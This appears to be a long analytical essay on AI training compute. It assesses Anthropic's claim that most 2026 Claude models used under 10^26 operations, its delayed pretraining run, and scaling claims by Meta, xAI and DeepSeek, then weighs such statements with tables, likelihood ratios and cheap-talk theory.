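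Estimating the cost of 10^26 operations requires assumptions about a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed that engineers achieve in practice, and the chip's hourly price. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. The prices below are assumed rental rates.

| | Low | Middle | High |
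|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Share achieved | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $2 | $3 |
| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | 23 million | 69 million | 93 million |
| Cost | $46 million | $139 million | $278 million |

In the middle case, 25,000 of these chips would finish in about 116 days. The table covers one model's training and leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the experiments before a run.

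By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 2 × 10^25 operations, assuming it cost $30 million. A 2026 model just below the limit would have used four or five times as many. That is compatible with the claim in SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Anthropic, along with xAI and especially Google, gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much larger the runs became.

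The loss series offers a rough test of Kaplan's claim that algorithms did more. Anthropic's loss fell 13%, from 0.279 for the Sonnet to 0.243 for Opus 5.5. With the 2020 exponent, compute alone would have had to grow about sixteenfold to achieve this, and by more if part of the loss is irreducible. Sixteen times the Sonnet's compute is about 3.5 × 10^26. So if Opus 5.5 was among the models under the limit, better methods must account for much of the fall. If it wasn't, compute could in principle explain most of it. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the models under the limit.

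Comparing the figure with Amodei's forecasts takes more care, because he usually talked about what companies would spend or build. He had told Lex Fridman that spending would pass $10 billion in 2026, some 70 times the middle estimate above. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, $10 billion buys 250,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. But Anthropic could own such a cluster, train every 2026 Claude on a small part of it, and use the rest for experiments and customers. The disclosure is therefore consistent with his forecasts about total spending. It is evidence against the inference that each leading model would soon cost billions, and against the January 2025 argument if "spend more" meant spending more on each run.

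Outside estimates of training compute were too high for at least some models. Analysts usually assume six operations per parameter per token, counting only the active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. They then guess the number of parameters from prices, chips and likely profit margins. Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 0.73 × 10^26. He chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm it. But the revision shows that the public evidence had constrained the estimate only loosely, since plausible changes to two guesses cut it by three-quarters.

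*My picture of the present in AI*, written before the disclosure, called Mythos plausibly one of the first models big enough to use 10^27 operations, ten times the limit. That estimate could still be right, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions, though Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 in his December comment. He also noted that nobody knows what kind of operations Anthropic counted. An 8-bit operation costs half as much as a 16-bit one on older chips, and less than a quarter as much on Nvidia's newest, so two runs with the same total can differ greatly in cost.

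### A number that matters to lawmakers

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model, and its developer takes on safety duties. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and RL together with the original run, which matches McCandlish's clarification. If many of the strongest Claude models are below that threshold, the laws miss much of what legislators meant to cover.

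IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a rule based on 10^26 FLOPs alone would overlook some capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it had described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers, which is about $14 million of compute in the middle case. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

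The disclosure thus supported a position that Anthropic had taken six months earlier, which is a reason to read it carefully. But it could also work against Anthropic's interests. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models between the two thresholds, though he admitted he couldn't see rivals' figures. He also said that publishing put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have kept quiet and let its models pass under the old threshold.

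Still, the cost to Anthropic may be modest. It has already written a compliance framework for SB 53, as thezvi mentions, so extending it to more models costs less than a rival would spend starting from nothing. The claim that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors is also welcome news for shareholders two weeks after a stock-market listing, although a listed company takes legal risks if it misleads them. That claim is the weakest part of the statement, since by McCandlish's own account Anthropic lacks the data to prove it.

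The disclosure also troubled people who want governments to slow AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN thought it was very bad news for such plans and cited Plan A, which relies on the idea that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 25,000 older chips can produce a leading model in four months, inspectors would have many more clusters to watch. Another commenter thought that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov was less alarmed. He argued that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take about 10^26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. His argument depends on his guess about Fable 5's compute, which Anthropic withheld.

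### The delayed run

On 30 November, four days before the compute disclosure, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement paragraph. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it then had, and wanted to improve both, including the protection of the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

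Anthropic delayed the start of one run and did not announce a stop to all pretraining, so StanislavKrym's title slightly overstates the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to the essay's notes, smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part, but by no means all, of the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. An Associated Press story, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

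Amodei presents postponing a bigger base model as a serious concession, which suggests he thinks such models are still worth a lot. If the company's lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Anthropic's security work also suggests that it considers its models valuable enough to steal. UA.News says that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

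Nesov guesses that the delayed model is larger than Fable and will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold. At the middle price, that would cost roughly $2 billion, much nearer to the sums Amodei has forecast since 2024. On this reading, Anthropic is following one strategy, improving its recipe cheaply on small runs in 2026 and then applying it at scale in 2027. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the size.

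The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds. Amodei once estimated that better methods bring a fourfold gain each year, and at that rate six weeks of continued research would let the same chips do the work of about 17% more chips. Anthropic can also use the chips for experiments or customers in the meantime. Nesov expects the larger model to target hardware that becomes available in 2027, and if some of that was due to arrive around January, the delay may have set Anthropic back even less. Amodei also benefits from being seen to make a sacrifice. thezvi quotes him as saying that many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, though the AP doesn't attribute the rise to the essay.

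None of this makes the announcement insincere, and moving more than a hundred people is hard to fake for long, because they would notice. The delay is much harder to check. Amodei revealed the November date and its postponement together, so there was no earlier public schedule to compare them with. Outsiders also couldn't distinguish a deliberate delay from one caused by late chips or an unfinished training recipe. The eventual release date won't help much, since post-training and safety tests take varying amounts of time.

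In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, Anthropic proposed to report how it divides its compute and to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies might do this. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, purpose, model and data, and publish the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. Dean and Larsen argue that the log alone would not be reliable enough, because a company under pressure could mislabel its work, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6%.

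A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations would occupy 250,000 H100-class chips for almost six months, so an evaluator with an accurate log could easily see whether it had started in November. To learn when Anthropic had meant to start, the evaluator would need planning documents and conversations with staff. Such access is possible, since METR was allowed to review internal data and interview employees when it estimated Anthropic's pace of research. But thezvi complains that the laboratories aren't giving embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A pretraining schedule, like the amount of compute used to train each Claude model, is the sort of secret a company would want to protect.

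## Meta, xAI and DeepSeek: statements from companies trying to catch up

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek spent 2025 trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta, which owns Facebook, described a giant model that it hadn't finished. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertised how many times more compute it was using than before. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, admitted that training its latest model with too little compute had left gaps in the model's knowledge, and said it would do more pretraining.

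### Meta: the unreleased Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta called Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs" and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several maths and science benchmarks. Meta had not yet released Behemoth because it was "still training".

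Meta published more figures about this run than OpenAI gave for GPT-4.5 or Google for Gemini 3. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. Meta pretrained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, using 32,000 GPUs that each performed 390 trillion operations a second. A forum post, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, calculates from these figures that the run took about 5 × 10^25 operations, some 30% more than Meta's largest Llama 3 model. At the speed Meta reported, such a run would take about 48 days without interruptions.

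Meta also described running RL on Behemoth, so pretraining was probably complete by then, and "still training" probably referred to post-training. If so, Meta already knew how good its base model was.

Outsiders couldn't test the benchmark claim because they didn't have Behemoth's weights. Meta had also compared Behemoth with models that answer without long reasoning. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the early version of Behemoth trailed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which reason at length. GPT-4.5 had also trailed reasoning models five weeks earlier.

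The models that Meta did release were easier to check. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It disclosed that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", but the disclosure was easy to miss. The version people could download was different, and AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

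Nine months later Behemoth was still a preview, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the model family. When Meta announced its next model in April 2026, it called Maverick "our previous model" and didn't mention Behemoth.

Meta didn't explain in its announcements why it held Behemoth back. The model had 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, so it would have been expensive to run, and Meta had presented it from the start as a teacher for the smaller models. Meta might also have held it back because the training run was disappointing. The decision is therefore weak evidence about the scaling law, but it means Meta never backed up its most ambitious claim of 2025.

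### Meta: Muse Spark and "an order of magnitude less compute"

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it said it had rebuilt its pretraining over the previous nine months, changing the architecture, the optimization method and the selection of data. It said it could now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". The rebuild therefore began around July 2025, about three months after Meta launched Llama 4.

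Meta said it measured the saving by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and comparing the operations needed to reach a given level of performance. It gave no predicted loss, measured loss or training compute for Muse Spark itself, so readers can't check whether the scaling law held for that model.

The claim is therefore about better methods, and it would hold even if larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The size of the saving also depends on how good the old recipe was. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the cost of a given quality of model about fourfold each year. Muse Spark came a year after Maverick, so at that pace a tenfold saving would be about 2.5 times the normal improvement. Either Meta had overtaken most of the industry or Llama 4's recipe had been inefficient, which would be unsurprising given that the company had just started over.

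The baseline is ambiguous too. Meta had trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth, which took far more compute to train, so some of Maverick's quality came from that larger run. Meta doesn't say whether the comparison counts any of Behemoth's compute.

Meta added that its new recipe was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release their base models, so Meta presumably compared its recipe mostly with open ones. The Decoder reported an advantage over the top base models on the market, which is a bigger claim.

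Meta could have demonstrated its claim directly, and at low cost, by using the new recipe to train a model with a tenth of Maverick's compute and publishing the weights for outsiders to compare with Maverick. If Maverick trained on all 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. A tenth of that would cost roughly $400,000 at the middle price assumed earlier for an H100.

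Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model without open weights. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also didn't disclose its parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods, so outsiders could test only the finished product. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth on its index and said that Meta had closed the gap to the frontier in one release, though it found weaknesses in tasks that require a model to act on its own. Meta had clearly recovered, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the recovery came from pretraining.

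In the RL section of the announcement, Meta plotted Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks against the number of RL steps. The rate rose with the logarithm of the steps, and accuracy on tasks the model hadn't trained on also rose smoothly. Amodei had described the same pattern two months earlier without publishing curves. Outsiders can't convert Meta's steps into operations, so the plots don't show how much compute the gains took.

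Meta called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder" and said larger models were in development. Fortune (2026) describes the ladder as a deliberate sequence in which each generation validates the last. That is a sensible way to avoid another Behemoth, but Meta gave no size or date for the next step.

### xAI: multiples without a total

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. In its launch posts, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) and *Grok 4* (2025), it described training compute only in multiples of some earlier amount. Musk did the same in an X post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* and in remarks quoted by R&D World. The livestream figure in the table comes from SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

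| Speaker and occasion | Claimed compute | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Musk on X, before Grok 3's launch | 10 times, for pretraining | Grok 2 |
| xAI researchers, Grok 3 livestream | 10 to 15 times | Grok 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 launch post | 10 times | "previous state-of-the-art models" |
| xAI, Grok 4 launch post | More than 10 times | Unspecified earlier training |
| Musk, Grok 4 launch | 100 times | Grok 2 |
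| Jimmy Ba, xAI co-founder, Grok 4 launch | 10 times, for RL | Any rival model |

The claims about Grok 3 are consistent only if Grok 2 used about as much compute as the best models of its time. xAI did not say how many operations it used to train either model. *Grok 3 Scales Up* infers from the size of xAI's cluster that the company used a massive amount of compute. The cluster had about 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. That makes a very large run plausible, but nobody outside xAI knows how many of the chips it used, or for how long.

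xAI's own benchmark table gives some reason to doubt the comparison with the state of the art. A model pretrained with ten times the compute of its rivals should know many more facts. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, Grok 3 scored 43.6% without reasoning, against 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. Eight days after xAI's post, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which scored 62.5%. Grok 3 did better than GPT-4.5 at maths and science, with 52.2% against 36.7% on AIME 2024 and 75.4% against 71.4% on GPQA, so it wasn't a weak model. xAI may have trained it on more technical text. But in July xAI credited Grok 3 with "unparalleled world knowledge", and the published scores contradict that.

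xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster, which by then had 200,000 GPUs. It reported a sixfold improvement in compute efficiency and smooth performance gains while training with more than ten times as much compute as before. xAI did not mention a new pretraining run in the post.

Musk's figure of 100 times Grok 2 is hard to reconcile with this. If Grok 2's training compute is 1, Grok 3's pretraining was about 10, and an equal amount of RL would bring Grok 4 to about 20. Reaching 100 would take nine times as much RL as pretraining. If Musk counted the sixfold efficiency gain as extra compute, the total would be about 70. He may have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL, though these are increases in different things. Ba's comparison with rivals was a guess, because no rival had published its RL compute.

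xAI's predictions changed between the two launches. In February it wrote that it was "preparing to train even larger models" on the 200,000-GPU cluster. Five months later it had used that cluster for RL, and the next step it announced was to scale RL to "unprecedented levels". The February statement had no date or size, so xAI can't be said to have missed a target. The change resembles OpenAI's in 2025 and fits the claim that new compute was going to RL.

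Neither launch post offered weights to download, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that xAI had published no model card or description of how it built the model. xAI reported a score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, nearly double that of Anthropic's Opus 4. This supports the claim that RL worked but doesn't confirm any of the multiples. xAI's main advantage over older rivals was the cluster it had built so quickly, so it benefited from the belief that the company with the most compute would win.

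### DeepSeek: an admission and a plan

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In its launch post, DeepSeek (2025) said that a high-compute variant, V3.2-Speciale, "Rivals Gemini-3.0-Pro". But in a passage of the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), it conceded that the model's world knowledge was less broad than that of leading proprietary models "due to fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek planned to fix this by "scaling up the pre-training compute".

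The claim and the admission are compatible because they concern different abilities. Speciale narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025 (96.0% against 95.0%) and on a set of olympiad maths problems (84.5% against 83.3%), although it used 45,000 tokens per olympiad problem, compared with Gemini's 18,000. It was well behind on tests that rely more on knowledge, scoring 30.6% against 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 85.7% against 91.9% on GPQA. This is what one would expect if RL had improved the model's reasoning but barely changed its factual knowledge.

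The base model was also old. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3.1 further on about 0.95 trillion tokens of long documents, and The Decoder reports that every model between V3 and V4 used V3's design. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips, at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which would take about 55 days. By the six-operations rule, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 340 trillion a second per chip. Meta reported 390 trillion for Behemoth, so DeepSeek's figures are at least plausible.

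DeepSeek also published a rough division of compute between the phases, which developers seldom do. Its compute budget for post-training was more than 10% of that for pretraining, and it expected more RL to bring further gains in reasoning, so its plan to pretrain more wasn't a retreat from RL. Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* took DeepSeek's admission of a compute shortage as clear evidence that compute decides who leads in AI, but DeepSeek blamed the shortage only for gaps in knowledge.

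DeepSeek's explanation was also convenient, since a lack of compute is less embarrassing than a bad training recipe. It was useful to outsiders because it led to a prediction that a bigger pretraining run would improve knowledge more than anything else.

### DeepSeek: what V4 did

DeepSeek tested the prediction in 2026 with two new models. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for the base models before post-training, all measured with the same internal testing system. The compute figures below are estimates based on the six-operations rule, and the V3.2 column uses V3's original training run.

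| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Estimated pretraining operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
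| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (maths) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro used about three times V3's pretraining compute, and its scores roughly doubled on the two tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek had identified as a weakness. Maths improved much less, and one coding score fell. With the 2020 exponent, tripling the compute removes only about 5% of the reducible loss, so a small expected fall in loss can accompany a large change on a particular test. V4's better data and methods also contributed.

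DeepSeek trained the two V4 models on almost the same amount of text with largely the same recipe, so they are useful to compare. V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3 but scored only 2 and 7 points higher on the tests of facts. V4-Pro used about four times Flash's compute and scored 25 and 29 points higher. More and better text therefore helped the small model only a little, while the bigger model learned much more from it.

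The comparison can't separate the effect of compute from that of parameter count, since Pro had more of both. In 2025 DeepSeek had blamed V3.2's gaps on too few training operations, but in 2026 it attributed Flash's weaker knowledge to its "smaller parameter scale". Flash may have had too few parameters to store the facts in its training data. If so, the 2025 explanation was incomplete, though building a bigger model was the right remedy either way.

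V4 is also relevant to the claim that usable data is running out. DeepSeek more than doubled its training text in a year and a half, even though it filtered out templated and mass-generated web pages to avoid degrading the model. It added long documents, such as scientific papers, and a larger multilingual collection. It didn't say how much of the total was new human writing.

DeepSeek reported sudden spikes in the loss during the run, which it traced to extreme values in the layers that route tokens to experts. The spikes returned even after it restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Its engineers fixed the problem by making routing decisions with a slightly older copy of the network and by capping extreme values, but said they didn't fully understand why this worked.

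DeepSeek said that the finished V4-Pro had narrowed the knowledge gap but still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that its reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. It published both models' weights under the MIT licence, so outsiders can confirm the number of parameters and, with enough hardware, repeat the knowledge tests. DeepSeek published no pretraining loss of the kind Microsoft later gave for MAI-2 Base, but outsiders can measure the released models' loss on text they choose. Magic used V4-Pro's base model as the baseline for its own efficiency claim, which it couldn't have done with an unreleased base model from OpenAI or Google. Outsiders can't verify the token count, so the compute estimate also relies on DeepSeek's word.

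V4-Pro's success is weaker evidence about the largest runs. Its estimated compute was a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in American law and about a fifth of the forum estimate for Behemoth. DeepSeek showed that a threefold increase in compute still produced good results at a scale larger developers had already reached. A run of 10^27 operations could have a different result.

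## What makes a developer's statement strong or weak evidence

The table lists eighteen statements from the cases so far, in order of date. It also gives the claim each statement addresses, where that is clear, from the five that people confuse in this debate (the scaling law, usable data, the cost of more pretraining, the last run, and new compute for RL).

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Measurement behind it | Speaker's interest | Later evidence |
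|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | Nov 2024 | Unclear: results had "plateaued" | None given | Little compute, new ideas to sell | Partly: OpenAI's loss stayed flat through 2025, then fell |
| Unnamed staff at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Nov 2024 | Last run: new models disappointed | Internal tests | Unknown; unhappy staff are likelier to talk | Borne out for OpenAI, not checkable for Google |
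| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Nov 2024 | Unclear: "there is no wall" | None given | Had just raised $6.6 billion | Not checkable |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Nov 2024 | Scaling law and data: a bet on both | Past trend | Needed money for bigger clusters | Partly: loss fell, but nobody tested the law |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Dec 2024 | Cost, loosely: easy gains are over | None given | Google's strength in research | Not checkable |
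| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | Dec 2024 | Data: pretraining "as we know it" will end | None given | Little compute, new ideas to sell | Not checkable: no date or definition |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Jan 2025 | Scaling law: "great", but harder | None given | Rents out computers | Not checkable |
| Mark Chen, OpenAI | Feb 2025 | Scaling law: "the same returns" | Unpublished projection | Launching GPT-4.5 | Not checkable without the projection |
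| Meta | Apr 2025 | Last run: Behemoth among the smartest models | Benchmarks | Launching Llama 4 | Not checkable: never released |
| GPT-4.5 team, OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Data: now the limit | Experience of one run | Wanted to look well supplied with chips | Partly: loss later fell, at least on code |
| xAI | Jul 2025 | RL: "at pretraining scale" | Multiples of an unstated total | Advertising its cluster | Not checkable |
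| Oriol Vinyals, Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Last run: "a drastic jump" | Not stated | Launching Gemini 3 | Partly: rivals agreed, but Google gave no loss |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Cost: returns diminish, still worth it | Not stated | Google has the researchers and the chips | Not checkable |
| DeepSeek | Dec 2025 | Cost: more pretraining would pay | Benchmarks | Lack of compute excuses a weak recipe | Borne out: scores on facts doubled |
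| Mark Chen, OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Last run: could match Gemini 3 "easily" | Unreleased models | Answering a rival's launch | Partly: loss fell from early 2026 |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | Cost: a tenth of the compute or less | Fits to small models, no losses given | Recovering from Llama 4 | Not checkable |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Apr 2026 | Last runs: two "surprisingly slow" years | Not stated | Had better models to announce | Borne out, if he meant loss |
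| Sam McCandlish, Anthropic | Dec 2026 | Cost: most 2026 models under 10^26 operations | A count, models unnamed | Wanted a lower legal threshold | Not checkable so far |

Later evidence contradicts none of these statements outright, but that is weak support for them, because ten are too vague to check. xAI's claim that Grok 3 had "unparalleled world knowledge" was fairly specific, and the company's own published test scores contradicted it.

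No speaker published both a run's predicted loss and its actual loss, so outsiders could not test the scaling law. Chen came closest when he mentioned that OpenAI makes such predictions. Most of the speakers were also launching a product or responding to a rival's launch or bad news.

The three statements that held up best, from unnamed employees, DeepSeek and Pachocki, were all unflattering to the companies concerned. The praise did worse because it was hard to check. Vinyals and Chen were probably right about their companies' base models, but they gave no number that anyone could look up later. This pattern comes from only eighteen statements, all of which attracted attention, and may not hold for the many that didn't.

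### How far a statement should move a reader

A reader can judge how strong a statement is as evidence by estimating how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the statement is true after hearing it equal the odds before hearing it multiplied by this ratio.

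Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all large training runs go well and half are mediocre, and that developers boast about 90% of the good runs and 60% of the mediocre ones. Out of 200 runs, they would boast about 90 good ones and 60 mediocre ones, so a boast raises the probability that a run went well only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that a developer would make some other statement 70% of the time if it were true and 7% of the time if it were false, perhaps because a rival could quickly expose a false one. If the statement was as likely to be true as false beforehand, hearing it raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 91% (70/77).

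| What the reader observes (invented numbers) | If the run was good, or the statement true | If not | Likelihood ratio | An even guess becomes | A 20% guess becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boast | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| No boast | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| A statement that is risky to fake | 70% | 7% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

With these numbers, the absence of a boast is stronger evidence than a boast. If nearly every developer boasts, a reader learns little from one more boast, but a developer that had the chance to boast and didn't probably has a reason.

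Optimistic statements from several developers don't necessarily count as separate evidence. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Nadella all spoke about the future of scaling within about two months. If all four had been clearly optimistic, and each statement had been independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would have raised a 50% probability to about 84%. But they were speaking during the same argument, under similar pressure to reassure people. Once one chief executive has said that all is well, the others will probably say so too, whether or not it's true, so the four statements together may provide little more evidence than one.

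The method also requires a definite claim. How likely Altman was to post "there is no wall" if it were false depends on what he meant by a wall. The real percentages are unknown because laboratories rarely announce that a run was mediocre, so nobody can count how often they boast about mediocre runs. The method is more useful for comparing statements than for working out a final probability.

### Cheap talk

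Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't committed to anything by it, and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel developed the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which analyzes how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more but wants something slightly different.

In an example with made-up numbers, a training run's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the company knows it. An investor wants to act on the true value, while the company wants the investor to act as if the quality were 0.1 higher. If investors believed exact reports, every company would add 0.1, and investors would soon stop believing them. Crawford and Sobel showed that companies can credibly report only rough categories. With a gap of 0.1 there can be at most two, which we can call "weak"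 for runs below 0.3 and "strong" for runs above it. An investor assumes the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A company with a quality of exactly 0.3 would like the investor to assume 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Companies below 0.3 therefore do better by saying "weak" and companies above it by saying "strong", so no company has a reason to lie.

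"Strong" then covers 70% of all runs, from fairly poor to superb. "Weak" covers a much narrower range, so an admission of weakness gives the investor more precise information than praise does. The speakers are honest but self-interested, and they stay vague because, given their conflict of interest, the investor would not believe a more exact claim. If the gap between their interests and the investor's grows to 0.25 or more, the investor learns nothing from any message.

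This matches the public remarks fairly well. An executive who calls a run a drastic jump may be sincere, but listeners still learn only that it wasn't a flop. However, the theory assumes that there is one audience, that it knows how far the speaker's interests differ from its own, and that nobody finds out the truth later. Investors, recruits, customers and lawmakers all read AI executives' posts, and the speaker's interests differ from each group's to a different degree. Some of the claims could also be tested within months. Both of these can make the statements more informative than the theory predicts.

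### Interests point in several directions

Money is the most obvious reason for developers to be optimistic. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, and owed almost $650 billion for computing, according to Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Estimates of this debt differ mainly in how they treat contracts that the company could cancel. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion in firm commitments, and says that cancellable and planned deals could nearly double the total. Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. It therefore needs to keep producing better models, and needs investors to expect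 that it will.

Statements about capability affect what investors will pay. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Claude had contributed over 90% of the new code in the company's codebase in September 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that the brokerage Citizens cited Claude's role in building its successor as a reason for rating the shares favourably.

Claims that compute matters less can also please investors. Cathie Wood, who runs the fund manager ARK, estimated that AI training costs were falling by about 75% a year, and thought this would let Anthropic build better models while rivals had fewer chances to learn from its most advanced work. Amodei guessed the same rate, a fourfold saving each year, in January 2025, so her estimate may not be independent of his. When McCandlish said in December that people overestimate the compute behind Claude, he was supporting both a tighter regulation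 and a popular argument for buying the shares.

Developers can also benefit from expressing pessimism about pretraining. It suited Sutskever's research company, which had little compute, and DeepSeek, which could blame its model's gaps on a shortage of chips.

Recruits are another audience for developers' statements, so a company that talks about caution may be trying to hire people. In his second essay on slowing AI development, Amodei describes telling new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead everyone to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

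The effect of policy interests on a developer's statements is harder to judge. An alarming forecast can support rules that bind competitors, and it also implies that the developer's product is extraordinarily powerful. In Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall says that some recent warnings may be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach the stock market. In The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the historian Margaret O'Mara contrasts AI companies, which call their product both world-changing and dangerous, with dot-com companies, which could promise "big, safe growth".

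But warnings about AI can also hurt the developers who make them, which is some reason to doubt that they are only marketing. Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring it political backlash, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

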